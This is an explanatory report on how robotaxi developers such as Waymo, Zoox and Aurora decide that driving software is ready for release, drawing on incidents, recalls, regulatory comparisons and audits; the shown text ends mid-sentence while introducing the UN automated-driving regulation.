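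The predicted collision rate combines real collisions with simulations of how near misses might have ended. Waymo compares it with the human rate and with earlier releases, so a new version that is safer than human drivers can still cause concern if it is worse than the last one. The criterion on impeded progress covers some of the harm that crash counts leave out, including stops near fast roads, delays to other vehicles and cars that staff have to retrieve.

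Waymo's criteria for completed work measure what the engineers have done rather than how the car drives. A team can finish every planned hazard analysis and still miss a hazard, so Waymo also assesses how broad and deep the analyses are. A failed test does not automatically block a release. If 10 out of 2,000 requirements have not passed, the engineers assess the risk from each of the 10 and track any risk above "very low". Assessing each failure separately is sensible because one failed braking requirement can matter more than nine failures in the passenger display.

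Waymo rates a bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, so that a serious problem is not overlooked because its outcome happened to be mild. For example, if a bug made the car misjudge the length of a parked trailer and the only known result was a sudden stop, Waymo would have to rate the bug by the crash that could have happened. If a risk stays above "very low" after mitigation, someone has to review and approve it, and staff have a deadline for resolving it.

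### Judgement instead of one number

Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can currently add up the risks from such different sources in a fully quantitative way. A company cannot, for example, add the percentage of hazard analyses completed to a collision rate. The criteria also overlap, so a simple total could count one near miss with a cyclist three times, in the predicted collision rate, the review of vulnerable road users and the high severity assessment.

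Waymo therefore considers the results together, and no criterion formally outranks another. Favarò and colleagues say a single failing indicator seldom makes the risk unreasonable. However, a single event can still stop a release or restrict a service, and both have happened.

With a weighted score, good results on unnecessary stops could offset bad results with pedestrians. Managers using their judgement can make the same trade-off less visibly. Waymo sets a target for each criterion in advance but has no fixed rule for combining the results. If a new version met ten targets and narrowly missed those for traffic rules and impeded progress, the procedure would allow one group of managers to release it to a few cars and another to send it back.

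The company could test whether its releases depend heavily on who makes the decision. It could give a second panel the reports from past reviews, without the outcomes, and compare the panel's decisions with the original ones. Frequent disagreement would mean that they do.

Waymo usually treats new methods as background information at first and makes them formal criteria only after gaining experience with them. This stops an unreliable new measure from blocking a good release, but a newly recognised problem may have little formal effect on release decisions for a while. Waymo separately reviews whether staff are ready to run the service and deal with incidents.

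### Who decides, and against which targets

Three levels of Waymo staff take part:

- **Method owners** each run one of the methods. They propose its targets and report the results for each release.
- **The steering committee** consists of senior technical and management leaders. It turns the proposals into guidance on targets and later drafts a recommendation on the release.
- **The safety board** approves the targets and the release, and is accountable for the whole process.

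Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each round of evaluation and can change them between rounds. It may have good reasons to change them, such as a new type of road, but outsiders cannot tell whether a target has become easier.

Even when a company sets targets in advance, it can keep testing new versions until one passes. If a substandard version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten such versions will pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The board should therefore know how many earlier versions failed, and whether engineers fixed the cause or merely tested the next version.

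### How approval limits risk

The safety board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude difficult conditions, such as dense fog, from the approved ODD. It can also introduce the new version gradually, limit the fleet's total miles, and allow more of those miles in some cities than in others.

A short example shows what a mileage cap achieves. Suppose that a company predicts 0.02 serious-injury crashes per million miles for a new version but cannot rule out a rate ten times higher, which is roughly the human rate in Waymo's cities. The expected number of crashes is the rate multiplied by the miles:

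| Stage | Mileage cap | Expected crashes if the prediction is right | Expected crashes if the rate is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cars | 500,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Wider release | 5 million | 0.1 | 1 |
| Whole fleet | 25 million | 0.5 | 5 |

Even if the prediction is badly wrong, the chance of a serious crash in the first stage is only about 10%. The cap limits how many people the software can hurt, but it does not reduce the danger to a pedestrian who encounters one of the cars.

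The company also learns very little about serious crashes from the first stage. By the rule of three, 500,000 miles without one would exclude only rates above 6 per million miles, which is 30 times the rate the company is worried about. It therefore has to monitor more common events, such as hard braking. If it expects 50 cases of hard braking per million miles, it should see about 25 in the first stage. If it stops the release at 36 or more, it has about a 2% chance of stopping a version that brakes hard as often as expected, and about a 2% chance of failing to stop one that brakes hard twice as often. This works only if the dangerous version brakes hard more often, and a version that fails to detect pedestrians might brake less.

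How the company divides miles between cities matters for the same reason. Suppose it can rule out serious crash rates above 0.05 per million miles in a familiar city, but only those above 0.5 in a rainy new one. If it splits 5 million miles equally, the expected number of serious crashes could be as high as 1.4. If it drives only half a million of those miles in the new city, the maximum falls to about 0.5, but it learns about the new city more slowly.

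Releasing an update slowly also keeps the rest of the fleet on the old software for longer. If the update corrects a known danger, waiting may be riskier than releasing it. The board should therefore compare the new version with the old one as well as with its targets.

### What Waymo leaves out

Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets. Their high severity criterion uses the placeholder "X%" for the frequency above which a scenario gets priority. Other Waymo papers explain how the company sets some of its targets, including those for collision avoidance, but outsiders cannot reconstruct a release decision from these papers.

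Favarò and colleagues argue that the industry and regulators should agree on what to measure before they agree on minimum values. This is a good reason not to propose a common standard yet, but it does not explain why Waymo could not publish the targets it already uses. Two companies could adopt all twelve criteria and still accept crash rates that differ by a factor of ten.

Favarò and colleagues also warn that the criteria are insufficient without good engineering and safety management, which their paper does not cover. All three levels of decision-makers work for the company whose product they are judging. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) explains that the United States has no federal performance standards for automated vehicles, so other developers, like Waymo, largely decide for themselves when their vehicles are ready.

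### Zoox adds up the risk

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* says the industry has no consensus on how to determine readiness. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, estimates how many miles its vehicles will drive per collision, injury and death (Zoox, 2026). The estimate combines the risks from driving software, vehicle faults and operations, including mistakes by remote staff. Favarò and colleagues consider such an estimate unachievable. Before any safety-relevant change, Zoox's combined estimate has to meet targets that the company derives from human crash rates on similar roads.

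Adding up the risks from each part of a system shows which part contributes most and gives a total that later experience can prove wrong. But the total can look more precise than it is, because it may depend mostly on the least accurate estimate. For example, a company might expect 0.5 injuries per million miles from the driving software, 0.05 from vehicle faults and 0.1 from operations, for a total of 0.65, or one injury per 1.5 million miles. If the figure for operations is a guess and the true one is ten times higher, the total rises to 1.55, or one injury per 650,000 miles.

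An estimate of total risk leaves out any hazard that nobody has estimated. Heavy smoke may have been one such hazard. NHTSA (2026) lists a recall of 105 Zoox robotaxis because their software might not detect it.

Zoox accepts that its total is not enough. It also requires the vehicle to match or beat ordinary human drivers in simulations of rare conflicts, and it follows ISO 26262 for the vehicle's hardware. Waymo predicts a collision rate, so the two approaches are fairly similar. The main difference is that Zoox treats its total as a formal condition for release, while Waymo weighs its predicted rate as one of twelve results.

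Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody can supervise it from a driver's seat. Zoox tests the software in converted cars with human drivers, but it relies more on simulation than Waymo did. Qi Hommes, a Zoox vice president, told Axios that the company started with a small fleet and compared the results with its predictions. Hommes said that three million miles now gave "quite a high confidence" in those predictions. That confidence is plausible for ordinary collisions but not for deaths, because even with no deaths, three million miles would rule out only death rates above one per million miles, about 90 times the American average.

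Zoox does not publish its targets either. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that Zoox aims to be "significantly safer" than human drivers but does not define "significantly" or give its current estimate.

### Aurora and others

Aurora requires a completed safety case before driverless operation. According to its *Driverless Safety Report 2025*, staff responsible for each process review the safety case, test results, risk assessments and operating procedures. A Safety Review Board of senior leaders then makes what the company calls a holistic decision. Each decision applies to a specific operational design domain (ODD), which for the first launch was a route between Dallas and Houston.

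Like Waymo's approach, this one leaves room for judgement, although it sounds stricter. When a requirement fails its tests, the board can have the problem fixed, reduce the risk or accept it. A completed safety case may contain failed requirements whose risk the board has accepted. Outsiders would find it useful to know how many such risks there are and how serious they are.

Aurora's *Preparing for Driverless Operations* reported that the company was 97% of the way to completing its safety case at the end of October 2024. Aurora launched the following April. The percentage measures progress on the safety case, not safety itself. If the almost 500 claims in the driverless case counted equally, the remaining 3% would be about 15 claims, which could easily include the hardest ones.

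Before the launch, Aurora also simulated fatal crashes involving heavy lorries on the route between 2018 and 2022. In 29 of them, its system could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, and Aurora says the system would have prevented all 29. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with failing to prevent about one such crash in ten. Like Waymo's reconstructions, these simulations could not reveal new kinds of crash. Edge Case (2026) announced its outside audit of Aurora's safety case more than a year after the launch, so it could not have informed the original decision.

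In its *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026* (2026), the robotaxi developer Motional describes a similar body, a Safety Review Board of leaders from across the company. Boards of senior managers therefore seem common, although three companies are too few to show that they are the norm.

Gatik, which develops driverless delivery lorries, has announced a framework for assessing its safety case. Favarò and colleagues cite the framework as a commitment to validate the decision that a vehicle is safe, which is different from publishing the rule for making that decision. Tesla publishes how many miles its customers drive between collisions while using driver assistance. Those figures describe results after release, mostly with a person supervising, so they do not show how Tesla decides that a version is ready.

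### What practitioners say

Interviews give some idea of what happens at companies that publish less. Song, Gao and colleagues (*In the Driver's Seat*, 2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving at nine different companies in six countries. They asked how each team decides that it has tested enough.

No interviewee described a single rule for deciding when to release, and none reported a generally effective way to decide what is "safe enough". Teams used requirements, test coverage, certification results and comparisons with human drivers. One interviewee described releasing software in stages with mileage targets, much as Waymo does. Two said they relied partly on experience when the results were unclear, and two others said time and resources affected how much testing they did. Schedules could force teams to accept known limitations.

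One interviewee described critical failures that occurred only occasionally and that the team could not reproduce. It is hard to tell before a release whether such failures have been fixed. If a failure happens once in 10,000 runs, engineers have a 90% chance of completing 1,000 runs without seeing it, even if they have fixed nothing. They would need about 30,000 runs without the failure to show with 95% confidence that its rate had fallen.

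The researchers found seven of the nine people in the sample through their own contacts, and most were engineers or testers, not the managers who approve releases. The study therefore gives better evidence that testers have no agreed rule for when to stop testing than it does about how senior managers use the testers' results.

Software updates may also come faster than companies can validate and recertify them. Saeeda and Abraham conclude this from their interviews, but they publish little evidence for it. The quotation they give is from a university researcher, who says only that new software can make the same hardware behave differently. More concretely, an engineering manager at a supplier said that crash-safety tests that used to be the same across Europe increasingly differ by country. A company that changes one shared model may therefore have to test it against several sets of requirements.

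CDEI's *Industry temperature check* (2022), a British government study of assurance more broadly, included a survey of 41 people in recruitment, finance and automated vehicles. For vehicles, the most pressing barriers to assurance included a lack of skills, too little guidance on best practice, and low demand for assurance both inside and outside companies. With so few respondents across three industries, the survey is at most weak evidence about the pressures on a release decision. It also predates the current accounts published by Waymo, Aurora and Zoox.

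### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some updates to a medical device before the manufacturer has made them. To get this approval, the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for such plans in 2022. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance for AI devices, a plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their expected benefits and risks.

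In an invented example, a company sells software that finds tumours on scans and wants to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. Its plan requires a test on 1,000 new scans that the developers have not used for training. The new version must find at least 92% of tumours overall and at least 90% in each age group, without raising more false alarms than the old one. If it passes, the company can release it without another application. If it finds only 91% of tumours overall, the company cannot use the plan to release it. Using the software to diagnose a different disease would require a new application, because the plan cannot change the intended use.

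Waymo also sets its targets in advance, but its own safety board approves them. The FDA, by contrast, examines a company's planned changes and test method before the results exist. This prevents the company from quietly relaxing the criteria, without requiring the FDA to review every version.

A company that tests many versions on the same 1,000 scans will eventually find one that suits those scans by chance, so the plan should require fresh data or limit the number of attempts. Such plans work best when the company can predict what will change. Retraining for a new scanner is a narrow task with a clear test, but an update to an automated car can alter its behaviour in almost any traffic situation. Similar plans could suit narrower changes to cars, such as teaching a detector to recognise a new road sign, if the company also repeats its tests of the whole vehicle.

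### Aviation keeps the software fixed

Aviation makes changes much more slowly. For *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, Hayes and Skogstad (2025) interviewed ten experts on aviation safety or AI, half of them in the public sector. The paper reports that Europe and the United States keep AI out of safety-critical systems and do not allow it to learn in flight. An aircraft can collect data for a later version, but the manufacturer has to develop and recertify that version before use.

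Waymo also approves a specific configuration, so it fixes the software for each release. The practical differences are how often the software changes and who has to agree. One interviewee described manufacturers who spend five years developing and testing a component and then leave it alone unless something goes seriously wrong.

The regulators Hayes and Skogstad interviewed worry that AI will bring pressure for faster releases. One feared that a new version would arrive before anyone had assessed how the previous one performed in service. Frequent updates cause the same problem for a robotaxi fleet.

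The study is explicitly preliminary, and ten interviews are too few to show how widespread that pressure is. But the case for stable designs does not depend on the interviews alone. If thousands of aircraft fly with the same software for ten years, all those hours are evidence about one product. The disadvantage is that a weakness too minor to justify recertification may go unfixed for just as long.

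## What failures in service show about the reasoning before release

Every release rests on assumptions, for example that remote staff will respond quickly when a car signals for help. An incident in service can show that one of these assumptions was wrong. Most well-documented incidents also show that the company could have found this out before release with methods it already had.

### Uber and Cruise

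In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, reported on the crash in 2019. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. The software's designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside marked crossings. When the software recognised the danger, it delayed braking for one second because engineers had added a pause to prevent false alarms.

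Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to catch such errors, but she had been looking at her phone. A few months earlier, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. A basic hazard analysis would have exposed most of these problems, including the car's heavy reliance on one person staying alert.

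In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but struck her. Its software registered a side collision and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. Moving out of traffic is normally the right response to a minor collision, but the software must first identify what the car hit and where that person or object is. STPA, the method that examines commands, would have prompted engineers to ask when pulling over could be dangerous, and an obvious answer is when a person is under the car.

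Cruise then lost the trust of its regulators. Its staff showed them video of the crash but did not point out the dragging. According to the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, poor internet connections disrupted some of the showings. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. If a company conceals what went wrong in a crash, regulators have little reason to trust the rest of its safety evidence.

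### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. They must stay stopped until the bus turns off its red lights and folds in its stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on too early.

Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, it sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and moved the car on to clear the way.

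The failed assumption was that new predictions would not change how the cars behaved around school buses. Existing methods could probably have caught the problem. Engineers using STPA check whether a command could end too soon, and the command to stay stopped is a natural one to check. They could also have repeated a school-bus test on the new software, but the test would have had to continue until the bus folded in its stop arm, because the defect appeared only after the car had stopped.

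The new software reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October and installed a fix on all the cars between 5 and 17 November. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, which already had the fix. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, believed the cars now handled school buses better than human drivers did, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

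The city's school district, Austin ISD (2025), listed 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, including one while a student was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo told the district in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have had the old software, because installation took until 17 November. But *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, in School Transportation News, reports that the district had counted 24 illegal passings by mid-January.

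One of the January cases resulted from a mistake by the human backup, rather than from the conflict between two of the car's objectives that the November update corrected. According to the preliminary facts in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

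Five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo's cars may therefore be better than human drivers around school buses but still worse than a careful and competent driver, who would have waited.

### Did the fix work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when every car had the update. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

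Neither fact shows whether the fix worked. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix lasted almost a year. If cars had passed four buses a week for nine weeks before the fix and two a week for 30 school weeks after it, 60 of the 96 incidents would have come after the fix, even though it had halved the rate. Waymo's figure could make the fix look better than it was, because a citation requires someone to record the passing and the authorities to act on it, and schools close in the summer. A more useful measure would be the number of times the cars drove on too early per thousand stopped buses, before and after the update.

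Waymo reported that it had validated the update successfully, but gave no results in the filing. By the rule of three, at Austin's rate of 1.5 passings a week, a field test of two school weeks without a passing would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. Showing that it had fallen by 90% would take 20 such weeks. Simulation can show much sooner that the software no longer makes the original mistake, but it cannot rule out other mistakes.

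Waymo had a similar problem on freeways in April and May 2026, when 13 of its cars drove into construction zones on closed lanes in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that some cars had failed to recognise the zone or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November.

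California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department noted the incidents had continued after earlier corrective measures. Waymo then took its driverless cars off freeways nationwide and issued another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles, while it works on a remedy.

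A company can prove from its own records that it has installed an update, but to show that the update works, it has to compare how often the product failed with how often it could have failed.

### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and drove on. The water swept it into a creek, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods*. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

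The system detected the flooding but responded wrongly. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers the system as it had been since March 2022, which suggests a gap in the original design rather than a mistake in a recent update. Flooding is a familiar danger in Texas, and engineers who listed hazardous road conditions under ISO 21448 should have included it. They would then have had to decide when the car should stop, which is difficult because depth is hard to judge from the surface, and a car that stopped for every puddle on a fast road would risk being hit from behind.

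On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the ODD, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This was a sensible interim measure, but it depended on the company knowing about a flood before its cars reached it.

That assumption failed in Atlanta a month later, when a storm flooded streets before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood advisory. One car got stuck three times while carrying a local newspaper journalist. She told AJC (2026) that it drove into one flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it took the lane with more water, although other cars got through more easily in the next lane. Waymo paused its service in Atlanta and four Texas cities.

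Engineers could have found this weakness by asking how a street might flood without a weather alert. A burst water main could cause such a flood. Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how its cars would respond to one. An ODD that excludes floods protects people only if the car can detect that it has left the ODD. For hazards that develop before an official warning is issued, the car needs a runtime monitor and a safe place to stop.

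### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected almost a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for an answer. Waymo (2026) described the results in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission.

The first signals went dark at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable problems. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number. Answers took longer, and some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself,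 and staff had to retrieve the others. The total includes some stops unrelated to dark signals, such as waits in ordinary traffic.

The company's backup for handling uncertainty worked well when one car needed it, but the power cut caused many cars to need it at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It differs from a rare hazard, such as a pedestrian in a bear costume, which normally affects one car at a time.

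Such a backup can fail quickly when requests surge. In a hypothetical service, 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary evening, 10 requests arrive each minute and cars hardly wait. If a power cut raises this to 50, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait seven and a half minutes. Average response times from ordinary days would not reveal this risk.

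Engineers using a fault tree would have found the problem if they had asked what could make every car request help at once. Waymo could also have tested its remote service by simulating such a surge. Outsiders cannot easily check a company's assumptions about demand for remote help. US Senator Markey (2026) questioned the industry and called it "deeply opaque about its reliance on human operators".

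Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and can mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. These measures deal with power cuts, but an earthquake or a failure of the phone network could still overload or disconnect the remote staff. From July 2028, a new California law will require companies to have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). The Chinese service Apollo Go had a similar problem in April 2026, when more than a hundred of its robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, as The Next Web reports.

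### Emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with police, firefighters and ambulances. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. The agency called this a functional insufficiency and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

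An event that is rare for one car can be common for a fleet. If a car met an emergency scene once every 20,000 miles, a rate invented for illustration, a private motorist might see one every year or two. Waymo's fleet, which was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025 (NHTSA, 2025), would meet 100 a week. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, called a school-bus incident an "edge case" in 2025. Within months, 19 passings had been listed in one city, so that description no longer fit.

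The letter contains no incident counts or rates, so it does not show how the companies compare with each other or with human drivers. Its demand that the companies prioritize the problem is still reasonable, because emergency scenes are a foreseeable part of city driving and they can stage them with real fire crews.

In November 2026, Waymo recalled its cars to improve how they respond to people directing traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions, but something then blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Staged tests would need to include complications like this, because a test in which the officer stays in full view would not reveal the problem.

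### A hospital algorithm with the wrong target

A learned component can also cause harm while doing exactly what its developers trained it to do. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documents a case in which American hospitals used commercial software to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The software predicted each patient's future costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

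The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients received lower scores. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

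Waymo's school-bus release made wrong predictions about traffic, which engineers could fix by improving the predictions. Better predictions would not have helped in the hospital case, because even a perfect forecast of costs would have favoured white patients. The developers had to predict something other than cost alone. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a mixture of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%.

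Comparing the scores with patients' actual illnesses, separately for each group, would have caught this before release, and the hospital's own records contained the necessary data. An accuracy test could not have caught it, because it would have compared the predictions with the same flawed target. The choice of target also matters for cars, because a model that learns to imitate human drivers may predict their behaviour very well, including when they pass school buses unsafely.

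### Leading indicators

Injuries per million miles are a lagging indicator, because the number changes only after people get hurt. A leading indicator measures something that should change earlier. It is most useful when it tests a particular claim in the safety case, so that a bad result shows which part of the argument has failed. UL 4600 calls such a measure a safety performance indicator. For the failures above, a company could use the following:

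| Claim | Possible leading indicator |
|---|---|
| The car stays stopped for a school bus | Early departures per 1,000 stopped buses, counted from the buses' own cameras |
| Remote staff answer in time | Requests per minute, as a share of what the staff can handle |
| Remote staff answer correctly | Share of answers that a second worker, checking a random sample, finds wrong |
| Cars stay out of floods | Encounters with standing water that the weather controls did not predict |
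| Cars keep clear of emergency scenes | Times that emergency crews had to redirect or move a car |

In San Francisco, the second indicator could have warned Waymo before the queue formed, and the company's new alert is a version of that indicator. The third indicator needs a lot of data, because by the rule of three, Waymo would have to check 3,000 answers without finding an error to show that at most 1 in 1,000 is wrong.

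Some indicators improve while safety gets worse. If managers judge remote staff by how quickly they answer, the staff may look less carefully before replying "No". The company should therefore track both speed and accuracy. It should also check whether an indicator predicts harm, for instance whether cities with more hard braking later have more injuries. When injuries are rare, this can take years, so at first the company has to choose indicators largely by judgement.

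Field data should change the safety case as well as the software. After the wrong answer on 12 January, Waymo's engineers could have marked as false the claim that remote staff answer correctly, and looked for every other claim that depends on it. The cars also ask for help at dark signals and in construction zones, where the same error could matter. For each repair, the company would decide in advance what result would show that it works, and add the original failure to the tests for every later release. Until it has that result, it can restrict the service, as Waymo did with freeways.

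### Weighing the failures against the injury record

Most of these failures injured nobody, and Waymo's cars have had about 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets. One of its cars did hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, according to the NTSB. The agency is still investigating, so it is too early to say whether a fault in the company's reasoning contributed. Crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the crash rate per million miles is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

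If Waymo's cars had seriously injured a child in each of ten of the school-bus passings, the company would have had 13 serious-injury crashes instead of 3, still 78% below the 58 expected of human drivers. The failures are therefore poor evidence that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall.

For the same reason, the overall record is poor evidence that any particular hazard is under control. Adding ten injured children would not change the comparison's conclusion, so the comparison will not reveal a defect that has yet to injure any. It also leaves out freeways. California took both kinds of evidence into account when it barred Waymo from the freeways, where the fix had failed, and let the cars continue on city streets.

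## Who checks the company's reasoning

An outsider who doubts a company's safety case can act only as far as the law or a contract allows, and often cannot see the case at all. For example, California could bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because the state requires companies to have a permit to operate such cars. But NHTSA, the federal regulator, had no permit to withdraw, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

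### What a checker can see and refuse

| Check | What the checker sees | What the checker can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Internal independent review | Potentially everything, including failed tests and abandoned versions | The release, unless senior managers overrule the reviewer |
| Paid third-party audit | Whatever the contract covers, usually documents, interviews and site visits | A certificate or a favourable report, but not the release |
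| Approval before sale | What the law makes the company submit, plus any further tests the authority demands | Permission to sell or operate the product |
| Self-certification followed by recall | Usually nothing before sale; afterwards, crash reports, complaints and answers to questions | Nothing before sale; afterwards, the regulator can demand a recall |

Internal reviewers usually have the best information but the least power to act on it, because they work for the people who want the release. They can find out, for example, that nine earlier versions failed the same test. An approval authority can keep a product off the market, but it mostly sees what the company decided to write down. A regulator could narrow this information gap by requiring companies to hand over their internal reviewers' objections, including those that managers overruled.

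A recall comes too late for the first people a defect harms. It can also be a formality. When Waymo recalled its cars over how they behaved around school buses, every car already had the new software. Waiting does let the regulator judge an actual defect instead of a prediction.

### What TÜV SÜD examined at Waymo

In 2025, the German testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's safety case programme and its remote assistance programme. Waymo says the work took several months. For the safety case, the auditors reviewed the company's policies for writing claims, finding evidence and managing the whole process. They also interviewed staff to check that people followed the policies. They concluded that the programme followed an industry guide to assessing safety cases and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases.

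This finding covers how Waymo makes and manages its argument, not whether the vehicle is safe. An auditor can confirm that every claim has evidence attached and that staff review it on schedule without judging whether the evidence is strong enough. The flawed safety case for pedestrian crossings described earlier might have passed such an audit, because its claim about detection had 6,000 recorded encounters attached, all properly filed. To find the flaw, the auditor would have had to ask how the engineers chose those encounters. A well-run process makes it more likely that somebody will ask, so the audit is indirect evidence of safety.

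For remote assistance, the auditors watched the operation for several days, examined how Waymo trains its staff, and confirmed that its practices matched another industry guide. The remote worker's wrong answer about a school bus in January 2026 does not contradict the audit, since even well-trained people make mistakes. But the announcement gives no error rate, which a regulator would want to know.

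Waymo announced the results on its blog. It did not publish the auditors' report with the announcement or say who paid for the work, so outsiders cannot tell what weaknesses the auditors found or what they agreed not to examine.

### Independence when the company pays

A company that hires its auditor can hire a different one next time. This can lead even an honest auditor to accept a narrow contract, or to give the company the benefit of the doubt when a judgement is close. Auditors also have a reputation to protect, because a certificate is worth little if the products it covers keep failing. But when serious failures are rare, a lenient auditor may keep a good reputation for years. A regulator could reduce the problem by choosing the auditor itself, charging the company a fixed fee, and publishing the scope of the audit along with any unresolved findings.

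The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of a regulator relying on a company's own staff. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work, partly because it lacks the staff to do it all. Boeing paid these employees, although they acted on the FAA's behalf. The aircraft's flight-control software contributed to both of its crashes. During development, Boeing had changed this software so that it could move the horizontal tail about four times as far in one activation, and some of the FAA specialists who should have known about the change did not.

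The crashes killed 346 people. In 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that the FAA had delegated too much and that Boeing had withheld crucial information from it. Later that year, Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules for it. The FAA must now approve each person who acts on its behalf, and a company can face penalties if its supervisors put undue pressure on these people.

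Keeping delegation was probably right, because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than any outsider could. The more general danger is that a product changes after the assessor has formed a view of it. A robotaxi company that releases new software every few months could leave its assessor with an outdated description much more often than an aircraft manufacturer would.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

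On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (ADSs). The Korea Herald reports that countries approved identical rules under two treaties, with one vote for each. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 treaty took part, and they agreed unanimously. Under that treaty, the rules form UN Regulation No. 185, which provides for type approval. An authority approves a vehicle design before sale, and the other participating countries recognise its decision.

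The United States, Canada and China were among 13 countries that voted to add the rules to a 1998 treaty. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that each country decides separately whether and how to put this version into national law, and that no country has to recognise another's approvals.

The rules make four main demands on a manufacturer. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes them from the January draft:

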